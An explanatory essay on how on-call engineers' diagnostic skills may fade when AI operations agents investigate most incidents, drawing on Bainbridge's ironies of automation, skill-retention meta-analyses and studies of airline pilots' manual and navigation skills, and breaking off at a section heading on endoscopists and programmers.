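# Skill fade among on-call engineers when AI agents resolve most incidents

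## On-call work, AI agents and Bainbridge's argument about automation

When a software service fails, at any hour, a monitoring system alerts the on-call engineer, who must restore the service. Companies usually rotate this duty among a team, about a week at a time. A failure is called an incident, whether the service has stopped or only slowed down. Manuals cover known cases, but engineers learn to handle incidents mostly by searching for the causes of many earlier ones.

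Companies have begun to give part of on-call work to AI operations agents, which are systems built on a language model that investigate incidents and either propose a diagnosis and a fix or carry out the fix themselves. An engineer commonly still has to approve the agent's proposal, and has to take over when the agent gets nowhere. Both duties require diagnostic skill, which engineers practise less once the agent does the diagnosing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the general form of this problem for operators of automated industrial plants, and people who write about AI agents still start from that paper.

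### An ordinary incident

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's monitoring system sends an alert at 2:40 a.m. because 5% of payments are failing, compared with the usual 0.1%. The on-call engineer wakes and has to work out whether the alarm is real, which customers it affects and whether to wake anyone else. This is triage, and it depends on a sense of what is normal for that service at that hour.

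The engineer then examines the evidence. A running service produces far more data than anyone can read, including logs (lines of text that programs write as they work), measurements such as error counts and memory use, and a record of who changed what. The skill is knowing which data to open, and for that the engineer relies on a mental model, a working understanding of how the system's parts behave and affect one another. For example, the engineer might know that checkout calls the payments service, which writes to a database that accepts only so many connections at once.

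The change record shows that a colleague began releasing a new version of the payments service a few minutes before the errors started. The release is the obvious explanation, but a careful engineer tests it before acting on it. Only half of the servers have the new version, and the other half are failing just as often. So the engineer rules out the release as the cause, checks the database that both halves share, and finds that every connection is in use. A monthly reporting job has been holding most of them since half past two. Thinking of a rival explanation, and of the observation that would distinguish it from the first, is the most important part of diagnosis and probably the hardest to teach.

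Mitigation means stopping the harm to users, whether or not anyone yet knows the cause. The engineer kills the reporting job, and the errors stop within a minute. This step exercises judgement about risk, including what else the action might break and whether it can be undone. The falling error count also shows the engineer that the hypothesis was right, or at least not badly wrong. In the following days the team writes a review covering the timeline, why the job held so many connections and what to change. Writing the review exercises causal explanation, and reading it gives colleagues who slept through the incident some of the experience.

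If the team uses an AI operations agent, the agent starts work on the same alert at once and queries the logs, measurements and change record. By the time the engineer opens the laptop, it has concluded that the payments release caused the errors and proposed undoing it. The engineer reads the proposal and decides whether to approve it. If the engineer approves, the agent may undo the release itself, and afterwards it can draft the timeline and a runbook, a step-by-step guide for the next failure of that sort. In this case the proposal is wrong, but to see that, the engineer must think of checking the servers that still run the old version, and a year of sound proposals would have given engineers no reason to practise that kind of thinking.

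### How much of the work agents do

The available figures mainly measure whether engineers use agents, not whether agents resolve most incidents. Splunk, which sells software-monitoring tools, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% said they frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke. A large majority said agents help them notice problems sooner, and many reported quicker recovery, but 14% said recovery had become slower since they adopted agents. This may be partly because engineers spend time checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer, a burden known as the "verification tax".

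These are opinions, collected by a supplier with an interest in the subject from a much wider group than on-call engineers. More than half of the respondents had no way to measure whether the agents get the cause right, and only 58% said they could reliably catch a model inventing an answer. People in that position can tell that an answer came quickly, but they are less able to judge whether it was correct or whether the service would have recovered anyway.

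Frequent reliance on AI agents is also not a measure of the share of incidents they resolve. When a supplier or company reports such a share, "resolved" may mean anything from naming the likely cause to carrying out a fix unsupervised, which are very different for the engineer. It is therefore best to treat the premise that agents resolve most incidents as a condition, and to consider what should follow for engineers where it is true.

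The survey's breakdown by task is more relevant to skill. Agents now commonly look for root causes, tune alerts and draft runbooks, Help Net Security reported. People are least likely to hand over writing new code, and roughly one respondent in four keeps agents away from it entirely. This caution is sensible, since a bad alert threshold takes a minute to reverse and bad code in production does more damage. But it means that agents take over diagnosis early while engineers keep writing the code. If an agent names the cause of an incident and an engineer applies the fix, the incident may well be recorded as resolved by an engineer, even though the engineer did none of the diagnosis.

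Sahinaz Safari, who leads AI for Splunk's monitoring business, compared agents to new employees, who need closer oversight at first. But managers relax that oversight once an employee has proved reliable, and by the time an agent has done so, it will have been diagnosing incidents for some time.

How much practice engineers keep depends on how many incidents the team had to begin with. Suppose a team of eight has 24 incidents a month, so that each engineer diagnoses three. If agents take over the diagnosis in half of them, each engineer still gets one or two a month. If agents take over four fifths, each engineer gets one about every seven weeks. A busy team can hand over a larger share of its incidents than a quiet one and stay in practice, so a manager can't judge from the percentage alone whether her engineers will get enough.

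### What Bainbridge argued

Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, not an experiment of her own. In her account, a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to automate the operator away. The tasks the designer can't automate stay with the operator, as an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Automating the easy parts can also make the difficult parts harder. The operator is left to monitor the automation and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

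Bainbridge treated separately two abilities that an operator needs to take over: controlling the process by hand and diagnosing the fault. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills of this kind deteriorate without use, especially the finer points of timing, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a swinging output comes from a fault in the plant or from their own control.

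People often quote Bainbridge's line about manual skills deteriorating, and they tend to stretch it. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post that applies the paper to AI agents, Uwe Friedrichsen extends it to mental skills, based on his own experience. He codes less than he used to and now looks up things he once knew by heart. He may be right, but Bainbridge made a different argument about diagnosis, and that is the one that matters for on-call engineers, who need very little manual dexterity.

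An operator needs adequate knowledge of the process to work out a new strategy for an unusual situation. Bainbridge wrote that how easily people recall this knowledge depends on how often they use it, and gave the example of a school subject they had passed an exam in and never thought about again. People also develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises leaves them with facts that they don't properly understand and can't recall when they need them. In the invented incident, the engineer got feedback when the error count fell after she stopped the reporting job. An engineer who approves an AI agent's correct proposal sees the same fall in errors, but she hasn't made a prediction that it could confirm.

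Written procedures can't cover every possibility, so plant managers count on the operator to fill in what is missing. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Software teams would call the uncovered case a novel failure, an incident that no runbook or past case describes. An agent that can read all of a team's runbooks will probably resolve the familiar incidents first, leaving the novel ones to the engineer.

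Bainbridge's remark about the next generation of operators is more tentative than its reputation suggests. She reported "some concern" that automated plants relied on the skills of the former manual operators who ran them, which later operators could not be expected to have, but she offered no study of it. Her reasoning is hard to fault, and it makes the problem harder to measure. A company that brings in AI agents today does so with engineers who learned the work without them, so the early results will look good.

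Operators also rely on a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a running mental picture of the plant that consists more of conclusions and predictions than raw readings and takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly from automation acts on minimal information until they have had time to check and think. On-call engineers woken from sleep have always started without that preparation. An AI agent gives them more to catch up on, because the system's current state now includes the effects of whatever the agent has already tried.

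Some of the paper applies poorly to software. Bainbridge emphasized vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a quiet display for more than about half an hour. On-call engineers don't watch displays. They can sleep until an alarm calls them, which is the arrangement she recommended. Her other objection to monitoring applies very well. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge at some higher level whether they look acceptable. She called this an impossible task, since the person also has no clear grounds for overruling a computer that was given the job because human judgement was not good enough.

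She also named conditions that reduce the problem. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine do it so that the operator doesn't have to take over. Many software failures can be handled this way, with the team undoing the latest release and looking for the cause in the morning. But if a fault has been corrupting stored records unnoticed, going back to last week's version of the program leaves the damage in place. Frequent alarms also help, because operators who deal with them all day get plenty of practice in thinking about the process. She therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

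### Fading, never learning and losing track

Bainbridge's argument covers several different losses, which discussions of AI often group together as "deskilling". Skill fade is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work the person would have learned it from. Being out of the loop means that a person supervising automation has lost track of what the system is doing, which is a state rather than a loss of skill.

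Three hypothetical engineers show the difference between skill fade, never having learned a skill, and being out of the loop. The first has fifteen years of incidents behind her but has only approved the agent's proposals for the last two, and she can no longer remember how to tell a full connection pool from a slow network. Her skills have faded. The second joined the team after the agent did and has never traced a failure alone. He can't tell the two problems apart either, but that is because he never learned how. The third is in perfect practice but gets called an hour into an incident, after the agent has restarted two services and changed a setting. She is out of the loop, and she will be fine if she has a decent record of what the agent did and the incident allows her twenty minutes to catch up.

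In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley traced out-of-the-loop failures to a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening now and what will probably happen next. She attributed this loss to poor displays of information, lapses of vigilance and disengagement. Practice does little to make up for a bad display, and a better display would not help an engineer who has never learned what the readings imply. The type of problem also determines what evidence is needed, since testing experienced people before and after a period of working with AI can detect skill fade but not never-skilling, in which people never learn the skill in the first place.

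Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also describe both long-term losses in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on the oversight of AI agents. They warn that existing skills can atrophy and that people may never develop the foundations they would need to become expert in the tasks they give to agents. They argue that experience in a neighbouring field offers limited protection, since experts also rely too much on AI, particularly for work slightly outside their specialism. On-call engineers are often in this position, because each knows some of the team's services well but is on call for all of them.

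### What retention research has measured

For over a century, psychologists have studied how fast unused skills fade, usually by training people to some standard, leaving them without practice for a while and testing them again. These studies bear only on skill fade, because everyone in them learned the skill first.

The best-known review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), combined 189 data points from 53 articles. Across all the gaps in practice it examined, the average loss of skill was 0.95 standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes the average person from the middle of the freshly trained group to about its sixteenth percentile.

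Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which included problem solving and decision making, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. Earlier researchers had argued that mental skills should last better because people can rehearse them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues expected the opposite if people did not rehearse, and they left out studies in which participants did. An engineer who reads other people's incident reviews and thinks about what she would have done might therefore lose less than their figure suggests.

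Accuracy declined by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. The largest contrast was between test settings. People tested in the conditions under which they had learned lost 0.94, while those tested in changed conditions lost 2.07. The second number rests on only four data points, so it is suggestive at best, but it is relevant to on-call engineers, who may have to use their skills at three in the morning, in conditions unlike those in which they learned them.

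The review's evidence on how skill loss grows with time is weaker than its reputation suggests. Longer gaps were associated with greater losses overall, but the increase was uneven. Gaps of one to two weeks produced an average loss of about 1.5 standard deviations, and gaps of one to three months only about 0.65, presumably because different studies used different tasks. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the material. Half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less and three from gaps of more than a year, so any estimate from the review of how much an engineer forgets in a year relies on those three points.

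A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only training research relevant to the workplace and found a much smaller average loss, 0.38 across 111 effects. Skill decayed most on tasks with moderate mental and minimal physical demands, and least on tasks with strong physical and minimal mental demands. That fits the 1998 result, and incident diagnosis seems closer to the tasks that decayed most. Yet complex tasks showed only modest decay overall. It therefore seems fairly clear that mental skills fade more than physical ones, but how much more is uncertain.

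The most recent large meta-analysis covers only skills that produce a movement, such as resuscitation, and not reciting the steps of a procedure. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) first repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period and found smaller losses in the first week or two, possibly because the older review had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The journal article on the same project, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), uses 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Without use, people lost half of what they had gained from training after about six and a half months when measured by accuracy, 13 months when measured by speed, and 11 months when measured by a mixture.

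The figure of six and a half months does not apply to on-call engineers, because diagnosis involves almost no movement. If mental skills do fade faster than physical ones, the figure for engineers would be shorter, but that inference combines two reviews that used different tasks and methods. Engineers with an agent also seldom stop practising completely, since they still handle an occasional incident alone. The 2025 article lists intermittent chances to perform among the things that may change how quickly skills fade.

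Averages over all incidents can also mislead in the other direction. In the invented team of eight, suppose failures come in ten equally common kinds. An engineer who diagnoses three incidents a month meets each kind every three or four months. If the agent diagnoses four fifths of them, she meets each kind about once in seventeen months, although she still diagnoses something every seven weeks. Real failures are less evenly spread, and the agent would leave her a larger share of the unusual ones, which might teach her more per case. The retention studies don't cover whether people can learn from unusual failures without a grounding in ordinary ones.

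Tatel also pointed out that people relearn skills much faster than they first learned them. Many studies, Tatel noted, don't clearly separate what someone retained from what they relearned during the test, so they probably understate the initial loss. That loss hardly matters on a bicycle, where the rider wobbles and recovers, but in resuscitation the first compressions may decide the outcome. On-call incidents fall somewhere in between. An engineer out of practice may be back in form by the second hour, but the first ten minutes of a payments failure are expensive.

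### What changes when the automation is AI

The automation Bainbridge described followed written rules. Forty years later, Endsley argued that all of Bainbridge's ironies still apply to AI, and she added five new ones. She also restated her "automation conundrum", a summary of the research which holds that the more automation people add to a system, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take control when they must. On that view, on-call engineers become less prepared to step in as the agent improves.

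The first of Endsley's five ironies of AI, that it is "still not that intelligent", was based on the chatbots of early 2023 and now holds up poorly. The other four hold up better because each describes a problem that gets worse as AI improves.

People supervise a machine using a mental model of it, but a system that has learned from data has no readable rules from which to build one. Its behaviour may also change over time, so an accurate mental model may become outdated. The on-call engineer therefore has to understand both the service and the agent, and the supplier can replace the agent without the engineer noticing.

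People who realise that they no longer understand a situation usually slow down and look for information, but they are bad at realising it. Endsley cited a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought that the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. If engineers are like drivers in this respect, asking them whether they still feel able to take over will not reveal much about whether they can.

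Her remaining two ironies concern the proposal itself. An AI system's limits and biases are hard to see, and its recommendation shapes the judgement of the person who is supposed to correct it, because people anchor on a suggestion and then collect evidence around it. In the invented incident, an engineer who has just read that the release is to blame will open the release notes before the database. Fluent language also removes the signs people normally use to judge how far to trust information, such as its source, its age and whether parts of it conflict. An engineer can see a gap in a graph, but may not realise that data are missing when reading a well-written paragraph based on the same graph.

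Endsley's main remedy was transparency, meaning displays that show what the system has perceived, how it interprets the situation and how confident it is. Two meta-analyses she cited support this for both awareness and trust. She conceded that elaborate explanations are of limited use to people who must decide in real time, as on-call engineers often must. She also called for training to maintain people's ability to do the work by hand, and noted that there had been relatively little research on how AI affects that ability.

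Agents also produce intermediate steps faster than a person can review them. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. They also note that experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable proxy for what it will do. Their central claim is that oversight wears down the person doing it. Much of their evidence comes from people who write or code with AI, and they call the case "emerging" for AI agents in particular. Their work adds to Bainbridge's argument, in which the operator lost skill by sitting idle. An engineer who approves forty steps in a night is busy throughout but may get no more practice in diagnosis than that operator did.

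## How automation changed airline pilots' skills

Airline pilots are probably the most closely studied workers whose job has become supervising automation. An autopilot flies most of a typical trip and a computer navigates, but the crew must take over if the equipment fails. Pilots also train to a fixed standard and take regular tests in simulators that record how they handle the controls, so researchers can measure their skills much more precisely than anyone has measured those of on-call engineers.

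In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but they had become much worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was abnormal. Bainbridge made a similar distinction between manual control and fault diagnosis.

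Today's airline pilots still spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit, where automated equipment does the work and their airlines expect them to check it. When the computer works out where to begin the descent, for example, the crew should make its own rough estimate and compare the two. If this kind of checking counts as practice, pilots' thinking skills should survive. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether they do in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*.

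### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The researchers, led by a psychologist at NASA, recruited sixteen volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. On average the pilots had almost 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of that time in aircraft with a navigation computer. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator, flying into an airport that most of them had never visited. A pilot working with the researchers sat in the copilot's seat and carried out routine tasks on request, but never gave advice or pointed out anything odd.

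To test hand-flying, the researchers asked the pilots to follow a programmed route with varying amounts of help. Sometimes the autopilot flew. Sometimes the pilots flew by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which control movement to make next. At other times they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, 300 feet from the assigned height, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

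By this measure the pilots flew well. Together they made six such errors in 256 chances while flying the final approach by hand. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busy manoeuvre in which they missed 14 of 64 speed assignments. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off, yet Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact.

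The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to use in their early training but no longer practised. With the computer, a pilot enters the whole route before take-off, whereas a pilot navigating by beacon has to follow the flight's progress and set up the equipment again at each point along the way.

Fifteen of the sixteen pilots could tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, so they still knew how to work it. Their mistakes came from losing track of the flight. Four pilots read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and passed two nautical miles or more to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Another three announced that point at least three miles too early or too late, and six then flew the wrong heading.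 Only one pilot completed the exercise without these errors. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that a crew without the automation has to build a picture of where it is and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces them. One altimeter lagged, one heading indicator pointed the wrong way, and a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. In 47 of the 48 cases the pilot said something was wrong, but many did little to find the cause. Five pilots never consulted the other, working altimeters, and six never consulted the other, working heading indicators. Twelve of the sixteen pilots, including all five who never consulted the other altimeters, followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

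During the airspeed fault, none of the airspeed readings were reliable. Fifteen pilots flew so slowly that they set off the stick shaker, which rattles the controls to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, meaning that the wings will stop producing enough lift. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, and the other half had between 4 and 13.

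About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task in hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the autopilot flew, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in these errors between pilots. It was even more strongly linked to the number of stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots keep their thinking skills if they use the time that automation frees to follow the flight, and lose them if they don't.

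That explanation is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it. The researchers tested each pilot only once, had no record of how well the same pilots had navigated ten years earlier, and had no comparison group who still used beacons every week. An inattentive pilot may always have been a poor navigator. The hand-flying and navigation tasks also differed in difficulty and error limits, so the results don't show how much more one skill faded than another. They do agree with the 1971 experiment and with the retention research, in which unused mental skills generally declined more than physical ones. At the very least, they show that thousands of hours supervising a navigation computer don't guarantee that a pilot can navigate without it.

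### Recent practice and long experience

Other researchers looked for smaller losses in hand-flying and found them. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) opens with an accident at East Midlands airport in England. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to land by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the setting that makes the flight director prompt a descent, noticed they were slightly high, and switched the flight director off. They had room to correct the error, but the pilot couldn't hold the aircraft steady without the flight director, let the speed drop too far and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators judged that his manual flying was a significant factor.

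Ebbatson then tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one British low-cost airline in a simulator, straight after their annual licence check. They flew an approach on one engine, in cloud and a crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to abandon the landing. An examiner scored each performance. Ebbatson expected similar scores because all the pilots had just passed their check, but the examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable and notably weaker than the rest.

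Pilots' total flying hours had no measurable relation to their performance, but the number of approaches they had flown by hand in the previous month did, even though the average was only three. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches held their airspeed more steadily and made smaller, calmer control movements. Those with more years in older, less automated aircraft handled the controls somewhat differently but did not fly more accurately. Ebbatson and three co-authors published the findings on recent practice in a 2010 journal article.

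Pilots at low-cost airlines land often because they fly many short trips, while long-haul pilots fly fewer, longer trips and share the landings among several crew members. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline in 2014. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each and had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. In the simulator, the autopilot failed shortly before landing, and the pilots had to finish the approach by hand. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits that apply in a licence test.

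The airline chose nearly all of these pilots at random and rostered them for the session as part of their duties, so the sample was not limited to confident volunteers. But the two groups differed in many other ways. The captains were twenty years older, and their Airbus A340 weighs more than four times as much as the first officers' A320. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. The type of fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor, and recent practice mattered much more than total experience or time since flight school. However, pilots are not assigned to fleets at random, so differences in aircraft or career path may still explain some of the gap.

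A quarter of the long-haul captains broke the licence limits, while the 747 pilots, who fly the same sort of routes, did well by hand. The choice of limits probably explains part of the difference. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the licence limit is one dot on that scale, so a pilot could do well on their measure and fail a real check. Hand-flying skill appears to fade, usually to a level that is still safe and sometimes below it.

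Pilots are only partly aware that their skills have declined. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. But Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their skills more highly than their simulator results justified, and performed below the standard for certification.

### Does using the automation count as practice?

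All of these studies compare people who already differed. To find out whether working with automation preserves a skill, a researcher has to decide who gets the automation. Volz (2018) did this for flight planning in *Cognitive skill degradation*, in a project with Michael Dorneich at Iowa State University. To plan a flight, pilots can work out the heading, ground speed, distance, time and fuel with a circular slide rule or let software do it.

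Volz first interviewed six pilots about the work. They preferred software for exact figures but made rough estimates to check whether the answers looked right. They said this judgment comes with experience, and that beginners should learn to calculate by hand before using software. Someone who can't estimate has no way to notice a wrong answer, and the same is true of an engineer who has to approve an AI agent's proposal.

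For the experiment, Volz trained students with no experience of flight planning until they got a perfect score with the slide rule, and then tested them in five sessions two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three between, one group kept using it, another used an automated version on a tablet, and a third alternated. The 46 students who completed all five sessions got these shares of the answers right:

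| Practice between the tests | First session | Last session | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Alternating | 83% | 47% | 36 points |
| Tablet every time | 77% | 37% | 40 points |

The tablet group lost twice as much skill as the slide-rule group, so three sessions of getting answers from the software did little to preserve it. The tablet group was also the only one that found the last session harder work than the first. The alternating group's decline did not differ reliably from either of the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether practising half the time is enough.

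The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The tablet group started seven points ahead of the slide-rule group, which accounts for about a third of the difference between their losses. The students had also only just learned the skill, so their results may apply better to new recruits than to senior pilots. The slide-rule group got worse even though they used the slide rule every fortnight. Volz deliberately gave no feedback, so students could repeat a mistake for nine weeks. Doing the task by hand may not be enough if people don't find out whether their answers were right, which fits Bainbridge's point about feedback.

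It is also unclear which thinking skills fade first. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested 24 airline pilots in seven simulated scenarios between Phoenix and Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Gathering information, combining it and estimating appeared more vulnerable to fading than predicting, planning and communicating. This fits the failure to cross-check in the 747 simulator better than the navigation errors there, many of which came from not working out what had to happen next.

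The factual knowledge that seemed to fade most was how the autopilot, flight director and navigation computer work and affect one another. A pilot who has been away may therefore have trouble supervising the automation as well as taking over from it. These findings are tentative because each group had only eight people, and Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away from flying was not the only cause of the differences.

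### What went wrong on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes while the captain was on his rest break. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off. The two copilots had been supervising a quiet cruise and suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. The flight controls had also switched to a mode without their usual stall protection.

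The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, with the stall warning sounding for most of a minute. The probes cleared quickly, but the crew never recognised the stall, and when the captain returned to the cockpit, he could not work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

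Haslbeck and colleagues, like many others, cite the accident as a prominent sign of inadequate manual flying skills. The investigators gave a more complicated account, because they thought surprise played a large part in the first, exaggerated control movements. Surprise can unsettle even a well-practised pilot, although well-drilled responses may make it less damaging.

The displays also misled the crew. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the aircraft's computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning came back. The flight director also reappeared at times with instructions to pull up. Hand-flying practice could not have corrected this design, but a pilot who understood stalls better might have distrusted these cues.

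The BEA found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Because they couldn't lose skills they had never learned, the accident is weak evidence of skill fade and better evidence of a training gap that reliable automation had hidden. Other crews had lost their speed readings to ice in the same family of aircraft and continued safely, so the situation was survivable, but we can't determine from a single accident how much each cause contributed. In the blocked-airspeed test in the 747 simulator, half of the pilots struggled to make sense of the readings, even though they knew researchers were observing them and they faced no real emergency.

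### What regulators did

The main US rule about recent practice, which predates these studies, requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. They may do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must complete three under supervision, with an engine failure on one of the take-offs, before flying passengers again. Rules for private flying also require recent practice, and are stricter for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding. When Casner and colleagues described these rules in 2014, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in clear weather, but lost the right to fly on instruments after six months.

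In 2013 the FAA also widened the simulator training that airline pilots must do. Airlines had until March 2019 to add hand-flying with unreliable airspeed, slow flight and recovery from a full stall, all of which the Air France 447 crash had shown to be necessary. In the same year the FAA warned in a safety alert that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand when conditions allowed. A second alert in 2017 covered training for manual flying. The FAA's November 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management covers manual flying as well as monitoring and the management of automated systems. Airlines must follow the rules on recency and simulator training, but the circular is only advice.

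There is little direct evidence that these measures preserve skill, and some of the indirect evidence is discouraging. The long-haul captains in the 2014 comparison landed more than three times as often as the US minimum, yet seven of the 27 exceeded the licence limits. They had four simulator sessions a year, the same as the first officers. Haslbeck and colleagues inferred that everyday flying explained the difference between the two groups, although the captains' most recent sessions had focused more on command decisions than on handling.

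The study by Lubold and colleagues comes closest to testing the 90-day rule, because it compared pilots who met the rule with pilots who no longer did. Those who had been away for a year or more appeared to gather information, combine it and estimate slightly less often than the other pilots. That is a modest difference for such a long absence, but the groups were too small to show whether 90 days is a sensible limit.

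Seven of the sixteen 747 pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggested that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. The new simulator exercises may be more varied, but the pilots were tested before airlines had to adopt them, so the results don't show whether the exercises work.

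Encouraging pilots to fly by hand has better support, since pilots who had done it more often in the past month flew more precisely. That link may partly reflect choice, because pilots who already fly well by hand are likely to do it more. Hand flying would also help mainly with the skills that fade least. For the thinking skills, Casner and colleagues recommended more frequent practice, possibly on inexpensive computer-based simulators, or more active monitoring of the automation. They doubted that more active monitoring was achievable, because people find it hard to stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

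### What carries over to on-call work

Diagnosing an incident resembles the tasks on which the 747 pilots did badly. A pilot with a faulty altimeter only needed to doubt its reading and compare it with the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit. In the invented payments failure, the equivalent check is to look at the servers on the old version. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but about a third didn't make the check that would have identified the problem. A company that measures how quickly its engineers respond to alerts could easily miss this kind of weakness.

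Pilots' practice over the past month predicted their performance better than their career experience did, which is a concern for teams that rely on their most senior engineer as a backstop. Those results are about controlling the aircraft, so applying them to diagnosis is an inference, though a reasonable one if thinking skills fade at least as fast. An engineer with fifteen years' experience who hasn't traced a failure since the agent arrived may be less useful during an incident than a colleague with three years' experience who traced one last week. She would probably regain her skills fairly soon, but perhaps not in time to resolve the incident.

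The comparison with pilots is limited because software changes faster than aircraft controls. The controls of a 747 stay much the same from year to year, so a pilot who comes back after a break mostly has to recover what they once knew. Software teams change their systems every week, so an engineer who forgot nothing in six months would still have an outdated mental model. This makes the pilots' figures look optimistic for engineers. Unlike pilots, however, engineers write and review many of the changes themselves, and learn how the system fits together as they do so. How much this continues to protect them will depend on how much of the code they go on writing.

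Engineers also hold no licence. Haslbeck and his co-authors could report that seven captains had failed because there was an official limit to exceed, and examiners could identify the weaker fifth of Ebbatson's pilots because they shared a standard. No such standard exists for finding an exhausted database connection pool. Even if teams agreed how often engineers should be on call, a 90-day rule would be hard to copy because incidents are less standard than landings, and two may have almost nothing in common. Few teams have anything like a flight simulator where engineers could make up for a lack of incidents, although some stage failures on purpose.

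On-call engineers usually have more time than pilots. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes and couldn't pause the flight, whereas an engineer can often undo the last change, wake a colleague or leave a service partly broken while looking for the cause. Surprise and fine manual control should therefore matter less on call than in the cockpit. The greater danger is that an engineer accepts a plausible diagnosis despite having time to check it.

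An AI agent is also likely to be wrong more often than an autopilot. That could help engineers stay in practice, because an agent that names the wrong cause every few days gives them errors to catch. But this only helps if someone notices the errors.

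## Endoscopists and programmers tested without AI help

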